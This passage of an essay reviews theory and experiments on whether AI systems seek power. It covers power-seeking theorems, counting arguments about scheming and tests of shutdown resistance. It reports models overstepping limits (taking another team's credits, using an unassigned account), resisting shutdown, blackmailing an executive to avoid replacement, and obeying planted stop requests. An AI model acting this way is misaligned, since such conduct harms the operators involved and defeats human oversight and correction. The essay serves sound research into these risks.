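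Permuted interiority restores the tendency to choose flexibility. Suppose a fixed lottery gives A, B and C chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Another position starts with the chances of A and C swapped, but lets the agent move up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. An agent that strongly prefers A to C will still take the fixed lottery, so not every agent chooses flexibility. But an agent that only slightly prefers A to C will choose it, as long as the agent cares enough about how either compares with B. Because of these agents, a random agent is more likely to choose the flexible position than the fixed one.

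Tarsney connects these results to the goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can do nothing, which leaves it with a single lottery. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by staying inactive, survival keeps that lottery available and usually adds others. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The argument for acquiring resources requires more idealised assumptions, because few resources help with every goal.

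Gallow's Russian roulette example is consistent with the argument about survival. Tarsney's reasoning applies when an agent that stays alive keeps all its other options, but the safe option in Gallow's example ends the game and so rules out the choices that playing would open up.

### Why no ranking covers every choice

The four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be convergent, even weakly, for all the distributions that meet his conditions. This applies to any complete ranking based on a single measure of power, such as the average of the highest probabilities that an agent could give to each possible event.

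His proof uses two positions. With four outcomes, the first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three a one-in-three chance each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a one-in-two chance, leaving one in six for each of the rest. An easy-to-please agent that would be fully satisfied with any outcome except one chooses the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome and be certain of satisfaction. In the second, its chance would be only five in six. A hard-to-please agent that wants just one outcome chooses the second position, because its chance of getting that outcome is one in two there and only one in three in the first.

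To predict what an agent will do, we need to know whether it is easy or hard to please, even if we don't know which outcome it cares about. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions in which nearly all agents are easy to please and others in which nearly all are hard to please. A ranking that puts one position above the other will give the wrong prediction for one of these distributions, and a ranking that treats the two positions as equal will be wrong for both.

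Suppose the institute's computing agent can have either a backup power supply, which rules out one kind of failure, or a faster processor, which improves its chance of finishing exceptionally early. It would want the backup if it is content with any result before the deadline, and the processor if it cares only about finishing exceptionally early. Both items increase its power in an ordinary sense, and instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect one choice over the other.

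Gallow rules out such lopsided desires by assuming that utilities above the average are as likely as those below it. This is partly why he can calculate probabilities where Tarsney finds no general answer. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no evidence that its utilities are balanced this way.

### When almost everything is within reach

We can make better predictions about agents that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can have its favourite outcome, so no other position has a higher expected utility for it. This is true whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

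Absolute power is probably impossible in practice. But small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power had very large downsides.

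These exceptions matter a lot. Suppose an agent rates its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and that an attempt to gain absolute power will lead to the best outcome if it succeeds and the worst if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if its probability of success is greater than the value of the agent's present prospects. An agent whose prospects are worth 0.2 would accept a 25 per cent chance of success, but one whose prospects are worth 0.95 would need a chance above 95 per cent. If the computing agent already expects to finish its job on time, it has little to gain from seeking absolute power.

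Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be much more informative about an AI with superhuman abilities and a good chance of near-absolute power than about AI systems in a world like the present one. It may tell us little about the latter, because even the most powerful people today can't hope for such control, and seeking power brings risks and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. It would be most useful to calculate how likely the agent is to seek power when it would probably fail and lose a great deal, but this requires a well-supported assumption about where its utilities come from.

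An agent can have absolute power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else, so each can bring about any order they like. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. If one agent then had near-absolute power, the others would have very little power, although Tarsney leaves it to later work to say exactly when one agent's gain is another's loss.

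Tarsney's results also assume that agents care only about outcomes. If an agent might have a strong aversion to seeking power, no goal is absolutely convergent. He suspects that the weaker tendencies would still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. A developer who has trained a system to avoid seeking power has more reason to expect an aversion.

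### Is power useful by definition?

Gallow warns that a careless definition of power can make the convergence thesis true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then it is useful by definition. Cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will collect them.

Tarsney admits that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary but denies that they are tautologies. His definitions refer to the lotteries an agent can choose from, not to what it wants, so it takes a proof, though a short one, to show that agents with different goals would favour the same positions. His negative result concerns power defined as the ability to get what one wants. Under that definition, every agent could rank all its positions by expected utility, but nobody else could work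 out the ranking without knowing the agent's goals. A definition that leaves out goals lets other people predict some of an agent's choices, but not all of them.

Tarsney also argues that the results imply more than the claim that more options are better. If a position has more power in the sense of interiority, every agent with preferences will run some risk to reach it. In the example where the agent can raise the probability of any outcome from one in three to 40 per cent, an agent that wants only A would accept a risk of up to one in six of getting nothing. Tarsney compares his idealised relations to the theorem that free information never hurts a rational agent, which is useful even though information is hardly ever free.

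This answers the charge of triviality well, but it leaves the claims that matter most for AI unproved. We can't learn from a definition whether money would expand a particular agent's options without closing any, or what the agent would have to give up to get it.

### Which systems, and when?

A causal account should specify which systems will show the effect and under what conditions. Tarsney's results do this for agents that maximise expected utility. To apply them, we have to compare what an agent could bring about from each position, which we can sometimes do without knowing its goal. For example, if the institute's technicians offered the computing agent two extra machines with no conditions attached, we should think it more likely to accept than to refuse.

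That prediction, like Turner and colleagues' theorem, no longer applies if the agent has to take the machines without permission, because it may then lose the technicians' trust and help. Whether it takes them depends on how much it cares about the deadline, what it might need from the technicians later, and how likely they are to catch it.

If the agent could gain so much control that it no longer needed anyone's trust, we could predict its behaviour with more confidence. But we would first have to establish that it could gain such control, which depends on its abilities and on the people who might oppose it. We would also have to know whether its existing prospects were poor enough to make the attempt worthwhile, which depends on its goal. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and Gallow concludes that finding out what desires they will have,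 if any, requires empirical work.

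## Do results about most possible goals apply to a trained system?

Developers choose tasks, examples and rewards in the hope of getting an AI system that does what they want, so the system's goals are not drawn at random. Results about most possible goals therefore apply to a trained system only if training leaves it with a fairly typical goal.

Suppose training could give the institute's computing agent any of three goals: finishing as many jobs as possible, keeping every machine busy, or doing what the technicians ask. The first two give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, while the third gives it a reason to accept shutdown. If training produces the third goal 90 per cent of the time, the agent will accept shutdown nine times in ten, even though two of the three possible goals favour avoiding it.

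This objection applies to Turner and colleagues' theorems, which also assume optimal policies. Two later papers try to bring the theorems closer to real training.

### Aiming the same agent at different outcomes

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. It treats decision-making as a procedure with an adjustable setting, such as the utility function of an agent that maximises utility, or the reward function that developers supply to a training process. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some rearrangement of the setting turns every case in which the procedure favours A into a case in which it favours B.

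In their simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes the agent stay alive. The two swaps never produce the same arrangement of utilities, so at least twice as many arrangements favour survival as favour death. In general, if *n* rearrangements each turn arrangements that favour A into ones that favour B, and their results never coincide, at least *n* times as many arrangements favour B as favour A. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that at least as many arrangements favour B as favour A.

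Many procedures meet this condition. One picks an outcome at random and so survives two times in three, whatever its setting. Another has a dial numbered from 1 to 6 and chooses death only when the dial is at 1. A procedure that always chooses death does not meet the condition, because no setting can change what it does. The random procedure counts as tending to seek power even though it has no goal and doesn't recognise that survival is useful. The theorem therefore describes a pattern of choices that can arise without the reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind.

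The prediction also depends on what the setting controls. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has five possible actions at the start. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down a ladder first. If it is rewarded for the actions themselves, most ways of assigning the rewards favour one of the other four actions, and the agent dies. If it is rewarded for later outcomes, most ways of assigning the rewards favour the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful to developers.

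Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are more retargetable over outcomes. DQN, a training algorithm from 2015, explores so little that its agents never learn to leave the first room of the temple, and changing the rewards for keys and swords can't send them anywhere else. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room for a key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values will send the agent out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli infer that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world, although they call part of this argument speculation.

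Retargetability extends the theorems to many agents that don't choose optimally, but the objection about the three goals still applies. The theorem is still based on counting settings, and developers choose the setting. If they can aim a training process at a wide range of outcomes, they can also aim it at accepting shutdown.

Developers also choose from a much narrower range of rewards than the permutations cover. They might reward a football-playing agent for touchdowns. Most permutations of that reward would score one moment of play high and an almost identical one low, with no rule behind the difference. Turner has shown that considering only realistic rewards can strengthen the tendency or remove it. In one small grid, an agent can go left to either of two end states or right to any of three. Counting the states guarantees only that at least half the permutations favour going right.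 If the reward depends only on the shape the agent stands on, both left-hand states contain a triangle, and the right-hand states include a circle and a star, then at least two-thirds of the permutations favour going right.

The tendency disappears in his example of an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and loses points for every resource it holds at the end. The agent learns to throw everything away no matter how we swap the penalties among the resources.

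### Goals that fit the training

Even if developers choose the reward carefully, the agent may learn a different goal. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what we can say about the learned goal from the agent's behaviour in training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which that behaviour was optimal, and assume the agent learns one of them.

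Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which developers reward an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin in a test, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a state it never visited in training. It can shut down, which takes it to a terminal state it also never visited, or do something else. They argue that a goal that fits the agent's behaviour in training will still fit it after we permute the rewards the goal assigns to unvisited states. They can therefore apply the theorem about retargetability to only the goals that fit the training behaviour.

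The permutations they use swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurring state, which the agent can keep returning to. Suppose shutdown gives 30 points once, while staying in another state gives 2 points per step. If γ is 0.9, staying is worth ten times the reward for a single step, or 20 points, so shutdown is the better choice. After the swap, staying is worth 300 points and shutdown only 2. If γ is high enough, the swap always makes staying the better choice in cases where shutdown was better before. In those cases the single reward for shutdown must be larger than the recurring one, and the swap lets the agent collect the larger reward repeatedly.

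Each recurring state that the agent can reach provides another swap, as long as repeated visits to it are worth more than one immediate visit. If there are *n* such states, then for every compatible goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown, at least *n* lead it to avoid shutdown. Their share of compatible goals is therefore at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90 per cent for nine such states and 99 per cent for 99.

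Krakovna and Kramar's proof counts the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' earlier model, an agent that has shut down keeps receiving it forever. Suppose the shutdown state gives 10 points, a state that the agent can visit on every second step gives 8, and γ is still 0.9. Revisiting the other state is worth about 42 points, so the agent prefers to stay on if it receives the shutdown reward only once. If it receives that reward at every step, shutdown is worth 100 points. Even after the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 80 points, compared with about 53 for the other state. Some of the swaps that work in Krakovna and Kramar's proof would therefore fail in the earlier model.

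Which treatment is more realistic depends on the goal. An agent that values only its own activity gets nothing more after shutdown, but an agent that wants a disease cured still has what it wants for as long as the cure lasts.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects this goal at random from the compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
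- No state has a negative reward.
- The agent gives later rewards almost as much weight as earlier ones.
- From the new situation, the agent cannot reach any state that it visited in training.

The ban on negative rewards affects the result. If the agent loses one point in every state and γ is 0.9, it loses ten points in total by staying on but only one by shutting down. It then prefers shutdown under every permutation.

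The condition about the new situation excludes many ordinary cases. If the computing agent refuses to stop for maintenance, it goes back to the same jobs it did in training. Training gave it some reason to do those jobs, so it may well have a reason to refuse, but this theorem can't show that. The theorem also doesn't apply if the developers switched the agent off during training, because the shutdown state has to be new.

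The proof also requires something that Krakovna and Kramar do not list, which is that nothing the agent could have done in training would have led to the new states. This condition holds when, for example, somebody loads a different level of a game. If the agent could have moved from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one during training, a goal that assigned the unfamiliar state an enormous reward would have made its actual behaviour a mistake, so we could no longer permute the unfamiliar rewards freely.

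Random selection is the most questionable assumption. If the computing agent in the example finished its jobs on time during training and nobody asked it to stop, all three goals might fit that training. Training could still produce obedience nine times in ten. Suppose instead that nine compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown and one favours accepting it. For a 90 per cent chance that the trained agent accepts shutdown, training would have to be 81 times as likely to produce that one goal as each of the other nine. With 99 goals favouring avoidance, it would have to be 891 times as likely. Whether training favours one goal that strongly depends on neural networks and their data, which the theorem doesn't cover.

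### Could the agent easily have had a different goal?

Thorstad raises the same problem from the agent's point of view. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most permutations of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts only on the values it has. He calls the permutations motivationally inert because they play no part in the agent's psychology.

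He allows that the theorems might instead show that an agent that accepts shutdown is lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many sets of values that favour avoiding shutdown. He tests this idea with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who likes robbing old ladies, but he doesn't think he could easily have become that person. If we add the options of blackmailing and murdering her, 18 of the 24 possible orderings put a crime first, but the extra options hardly make him more likely to commit a crime.

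The example shows that we can't judge how likely someone is to want bad options by counting them. But it is persuasive partly because we know a lot about how people grow up and how rarely they come to enjoy murder. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to be good enough at moral learning to conclude that it should shut itself down rather than disempower humanity. That is itself a prediction about what training produces, and it is open to Carlsmith's objection that a system can understand what people value without caring about it.

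Krakovna and Kramar use permutations to represent an observer's ignorance of what the agent learned, so their argument doesn't need the agent to think about permutations either. In their model, the agent could easily have had different values for unfamiliar states, because nothing in training favoured one assignment of values over another. They therefore disagree with Thorstad about how much training in familiar situations shapes what a system wants in unfamiliar ones.

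### Does training on a reward produce a goal?

Turner (2022), who helped prove the theorems, raises a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward changes an agent's network so that the agent becomes more likely to act in certain ways in certain situations, and that a reward function does not describe what the trained agent wants. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, such as noticing rubbish and picking it up, and these need not have anything to do with the button.

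Suppose the robot later learns how the button works. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and put away less rubbish, so a robot that wants rubbish in bins has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected animals for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. He has since limited the argument to a common family of training algorithms.

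If he is right, counting reward functions is not the same as counting goals, because training on two different rewards could produce the same goal, and training on one reward could produce several. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that they speak loosely when they treat a reward function as a description of a trained agent's goals. Turner later added a warning to one of his posts about the theorems that it is a misconception to treat rewards as specifying goals. Krakovna and Kramar avoid part of the problem by letting the learned goal differ from the training reward, but they still assume that the agent has a goal and that a reward function can represent it.

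The objection counts against the theorems more than against the idea of instrumental convergence. Turner's argument about the button itself relies on convergent reasoning, since he expects agents with many different goals to protect those goals from change. His colleague Quintin Pope said that such an agent would probably want to control the button so that no one else could change its values. An agent could therefore be indifferent to reward and still have an instrumental reason to seek power.

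Some researchers doubt that trained agents will be indifferent to reward. In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an agent that chooses the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that only tries to complete its task, so training should favour the reward-seeking agent. Carlsmith's example of the grasping hand fits this argument, since an agent that wanted high ratings would have scored at least as well as one that wanted to hold the object.

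Another researcher, Steve Byrnes, replied that an agent may come to want task completion early on, before it has met a case in which completing the task and getting reward require different actions. If it understands its situation by then, it might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Turner has since moved somewhat towards Christiano's view, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins and may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that mainly pursues reward.

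Christiano, Byrnes and Turner were arguing about which computations training strengthens, and why. A count of possible goals contains no information about this.

### Counting as a way to predict what training produces

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They criticize an argument about scheming that Carlsmith had discussed in a report. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share people's aims while planning to escape or gain power. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, because pretending to be well behaved helps with nearly all of them, whereas a system that is not scheming must have benign motives. There seem to be more ways to be a schemer, so training would seem more likely to produce one.

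Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. A network that fits its training data could do almost anything with new data, and very few of the possibilities are correct. For example, there are 10 to the power 100 ways to sort 100 new photographs into ten categories, and only one gets every photograph right. If training picked among these at random, a network would have almost no chance of doing well, yet trained networks often do. Belrose and Pope conclude that we have no good reason to treat all the goals an AI might have as equally likely. They also doubt that AIs have inner goals distinct from their patterns of behaviour.

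One critic answered that networks now rarely fail in this way because researchers spent years finding methods to prevent it. On this view, someone who counted the possibilities before those methods existed would have been right to expect trouble, and nobody has yet found equally reliable methods for preventing scheming. This is a fair reply to the claim that counting provides no evidence at all, but it also implies that the outcome depends on the training method and that counting can't be used to predict how a particular method will turn out. Another commenter, who disagreed with parts of the essay, accepted that the strict form of the argument is very weak because it assumes that all AI goals are equally probable. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said he expected the best evidence about scheming to come from experiments.

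The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Training is meant to provide such a reason, so anyone who relies on the count has to show that training doesn't provide one.

The criticism also applies to Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem, although Belrose and Pope were writing about a different argument. The theorem lets a goal assign any rewards to unfamiliar states. If training selected goals that way, the agent in CoinRun should have behaved haphazardly when researchers moved the coin, because its values for the new screens would have been unrelated to coins or the ends of levels. Instead, it ran to the end of the level as it had in training, so what it had learned carried over to new levels in an orderly way.

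That isn't entirely reassuring, since the agent carried over the wrong goal. If we reject random selection, it follows only that we can't use the count to estimate the danger. To predict whether the computing agent would resist its first shutdown, we would need to know what it learned from its jobs and how that would carry over to an unfamiliar request.

### Is the danger in the plans or in how an agent chooses them?

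Some researchers think this discussion puts too much weight on what AI systems want. Rob Bensinger argues in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) that the danger lies in the plans themselves. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.) He imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. We know only that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as a fast computer simulation of a whole human brain. He claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The danger would come from the difficulty of the task, even if the plan's author had no ill will towards people.

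If that were right, we might be able to predict a catastrophe without knowing what goals training produces, just by knowing that an AI was going to succeed at something hard enough.

Turner answered this argument in January 2026. He pointed out that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, while Bensinger's claim is about most successful plans for a single goal. Turner called the second claim success-conditioned convergence and argued that both depend on how an AI makes decisions. To say that successful plans are usually dangerous, we have to say how likely each plan is, and a rule that favours short plans is already an assumption about how the AI finds and selects them. An AI that hates lying will choose different plans for the same task from one that hates people.

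Turner accepts that the world limits which plans can succeed. He imagines standing in a hallway between a room full of apples and a room full of bananas. Each room has a one-way door and he has only a few minutes, so he can't eat both kinds of fruit, whatever he wants. But the layout of the building doesn't determine which room he enters.

He uses "alignment tax" to mean the chance of success that an AI gives up by choosing only among safe plans. Suppose the computing agent's best plan, which involves breaking into another institute's machines, has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the deadline, and its best safe plan has a 90 per cent chance. The tax is then five percentage points. The agent's situation determines the size of the tax, but whether the agent will accept the lower chance depends on how it makes decisions. The danger lies entirely in the task only when no safe plan could succeed,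 and Turner says that Bensinger isn't claiming this.

A commenter objected that a fact about the space of possibilities can be a good explanation even if some unusual process could get around it. He imagined two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because very few of the possible arrangements are that uneven. This is still a good explanation even though a device that tracked every particle could succeed by moving the door at the right moments. Similarly, most successful plans might be so dangerous that an AI would have to choose in a very special way to find a safe one. The commenter did not claim to know whether this is true, but said Turner had not ruled it out.

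Turner allowed that a weaker claim might hold: training that pushes hard for success might tend to produce systems that choose dangerous plans, partly because there are so many dangerous plans to find. This claim concerns training as well as plans, so researchers could investigate it by looking at how systems choose plans.

Physicists can treat an arrangement of gas particles as typical because collisions mix the particles thoroughly. A trained system develops its plans from what people have written and from the behaviour its developers rewarded, so a defender of Bensinger would need a separate argument that these plans resemble a random sample of all the plans that would work.

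## Do AI systems resist shutdown or take resources because it helps their task?

Experiments can show how a particular AI system will behave, which a count of possible goals can't. In recent tests, some AI agents have kept working after being asked to stop, and some have used money or accounts that belonged to someone else. These are instrumental behaviours, meaning actions of the types on Bostrom's list, whatever their cause. According to the convergence argument, agents will act this way because it helps them achieve their goals. But an agent might also do so because its instructions were confusing, because training rewarded something similar, or because its training data included many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. To test whether usefulness is the cause, an experimenter has to change only how useful the action is.

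### Changing how useful a shortcut is

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most direct test of this kind. Dung's earlier argument about human disempowerment went directly from the claim that a means would be useful to an AI to the claim that the AI would try it. The experiment examines that inference on a much smaller scale.

The three researchers put AI agents in simulated workplaces with files, rules and software tools. Each agent had a task, an official way of doing it and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, a team's cloud computing credit is running out. The agent can scale back services or ask for an extension, but it can also move credit from another team without approval. In another, which resembles the task facing the institute's computing agent, the agent has to submit a job before a deadline and can do so from a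 more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. In others, the agent can interfere with the controls that are about to shut down a machine. The prompts never mentioned the shortcut, and a program checked the state of the workplace afterwards to see whether the agent had used it.

Ten models each attempted seven tasks in eight variants, three times per variant, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 for each variant. The researchers counted instrumental behaviour in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. They give the counts for the baseline and the blocked route. The other counts in the table are calculated from the percentage differences they report, except the count for monitoring, which is 86 minus all the others.

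| Variant | Shortcut | Official route | Cases in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden | Open | 4 |
| Agent is monitored | Forbidden | Open | 6 |
| Rules are vague | Unclear | Open | 14 |
| Task is critical | Forbidden | Open | 4 |
| Task is critical, with existential language | Forbidden | Open | 3 |
| Shortcut is permitted | Permitted | Open | 17 |
| Shortcut is permitted but useless | Permitted | Open | 1 |
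| Official route is blocked | Forbidden | Blocked | 37 |

The comparison between the two permitted shortcuts comes closest to the intervention test. Agents took the shortcut in 17 cases when it was useful and in one when it wasn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. That is good evidence that usefulness affects what these agents do. But because the shortcut was permitted in both variants, we can't tell from this comparison whether usefulness makes agents break rules.

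When the permitted route was blocked, cases of rule-breaking rose from 4 to 37, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. The shortcut was already useful in the baseline, but the agents had another way to finish. This fits Sharadin's point that an action is useful only in comparison with some alternative, since the agents mostly broke the rules when no permitted alternative would work. Comparing the baseline and blocked variants is less clean than the other comparison, because the blocked variant also had to give agents the ability to get round the block. The researchers therefore limit the finding to the mechanics of their tasks.

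Raising the stakes had almost no effect, but this is only weak evidence against instrumental reasoning. The agents completed 98.9 per cent of their tasks when the official route was open, so even an agent that tried harder when more was at stake would have had little to gain from the shortcut. A better test would combine high stakes with a blocked route, which none of the eight variants does.

Even with the official route blocked, the agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, and they usually left the task unfinished. In one pair of runs, two models had cut back services and asked for an extension but were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, transferred the credits from another team and said the finance department could sort it out later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. This is a practical example of Thorstad's philosophical distinction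 between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, because the transfer was equally useful to both models but only GLM-5.1 made it.

The models also differed a great deal. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models produced 29 in 1,344 runs, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, produced none. All ten faced the same tasks with the same incentives, so the differences must come from something about how their developers trained them, rather than from how useful the behavior was.

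Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then ran a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most cases. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes cut this to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report problems instead of breaking rules, stating the specific rule in the prompt, and providing an approved way to record that the task was blocked. With the last change, 14 of the 18 runs ended in an accepted report. Eighteen runs are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that the incentive to break a rule is easy to outweigh, at least in these models and when somebody has foreseen the problem.

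The records offer some evidence that the agents took the shortcut because they saw that it would help. AI models reviewed all 86 cases, without access to the agents' private reasoning, and judged that 83 were real shortcuts aimed at the task. The other three included two runs in which the scoring program had apparently misread a harmless command. In 78 of the 83, the agent itself connected the shortcut with its task, in 74 it had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the rule. However, what an agent writes about its actions may not reflect what caused them, and people have not validated these classifications.

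The researchers think their results support the idea that instrumental incentives partly cause the behaviour, but they found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. They also point out that usefulness for a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals. For example, an agent that takes credit to keep a service running has shown that it will use a means to an end, but not that it would use the same means for almost any end.

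### Stopping an agent partway through

The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research, an independent research group. The fullest published account is a 2026 journal article, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, by Jeremy Schlatter and two co-authors. They asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* singles out OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, which resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

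In that version of the test, nobody had told the models to accept shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

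After Palisade released an earlier version of these results in 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the cause. They suspected confusion about whether solving the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority, rather than a drive to survive. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter standard, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. An advance instruction to comply raised this to 84 per cent. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, Gemini complied every time. It still did so when they said that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

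They also moved the shutdown request to after Gemini had handed in its answers, and it again complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. If these models had been pursuing survival for its own sake, they should have resisted shutdown even after finishing the maths.

Palisade's researchers accepted most of this. One of them replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive, and that the two groups agreed on something like a drive to complete tasks. The groups still disagreed about how much a clear instruction reduces resistance. Palisade had told models that the instruction to allow shutdown took precedence over all others, and some models still resisted.

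Other readers thought the explanation from ambiguous instructions missed the point. A model that acts to stop a shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its task is reasoning exactly as Omohundro's chess robot would. On this view, a clear instruction works because current models put following instructions ahead of finishing, but the instrumental reasoning remains. The reply was that a model may resist shutdown because it would interrupt a task somebody has just assigned, or because training gave it a general tendency to preserve itself. The maths test is evidence only of the first, and people can deal with that by changing the assignment.

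The maths test is consistent with both sides' explanations, because its most informative comparison changes two things at once. When the shutdown comes after the answers, staying on no longer helps with the task and the two instructions no longer conflict, so either change could explain why the resistance disappeared. An experimenter could separate them by keeping the original instructions but telling the model that another copy will continue its work. Shutdown would then no longer hinder the task, but it would be as unclear as before which instruction takes priority. If the model still resisted, usefulness to the task would be a poor explanation.

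An experiment by Anthropic came closer to removing the usefulness of avoiding shutdown for a task, and models still tried to avoid it. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails and learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies, and many behaved similarly. In one variant, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system shared their goals. Most still resorted to blackmail. Some distrusted the email's description of the replacement, and some simply stated that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

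In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) attributes the results of Anthropic, Palisade and others to instrumental convergence, not survival instincts. This explanation fits the maths test well, but the blackmail variant is harder to explain this way because the models had no assigned goal that the shutdown would frustrate. They may have had some other goal, such as being useful to the company, but if we can always suppose an unseen goal, no experiment could count against the explanation. Chin also notes that newer Claude models score at or close to zero on the original blackmail test, so training could largely suppress the behaviour there, whatever its cause.

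### Stop requests that an agent can check

A well-designed agent should ignore some requests to stop, such as one that someone has planted in a file or web page to sabotage its work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave agents a way to check whether a request came from their operator.

The researchers took a recording of an agent at work, cut it at some point, inserted a request to stop and asked a model what it would do next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, check the request's digital signature or propose another step of the task, which the researchers didn't carry out. They tested seven models on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and AI assistants. They used 50 tasks or conversations from each source, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption,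 for a total of 63,000 tests.

The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three.

In an earlier set of runs without the signature check, rates of non-compliance were mostly much higher. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply in 47.5 per cent of tests, and Fable 5, which complied in every test with the check, failed in 23 per cent without it. The researchers also planted fake requests in the data that agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. Some apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be caution about where a request came from. But caution can't explain all of it, because in 77 per cent of the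 failures without the check, the model gave no sign of objecting and continued its task.

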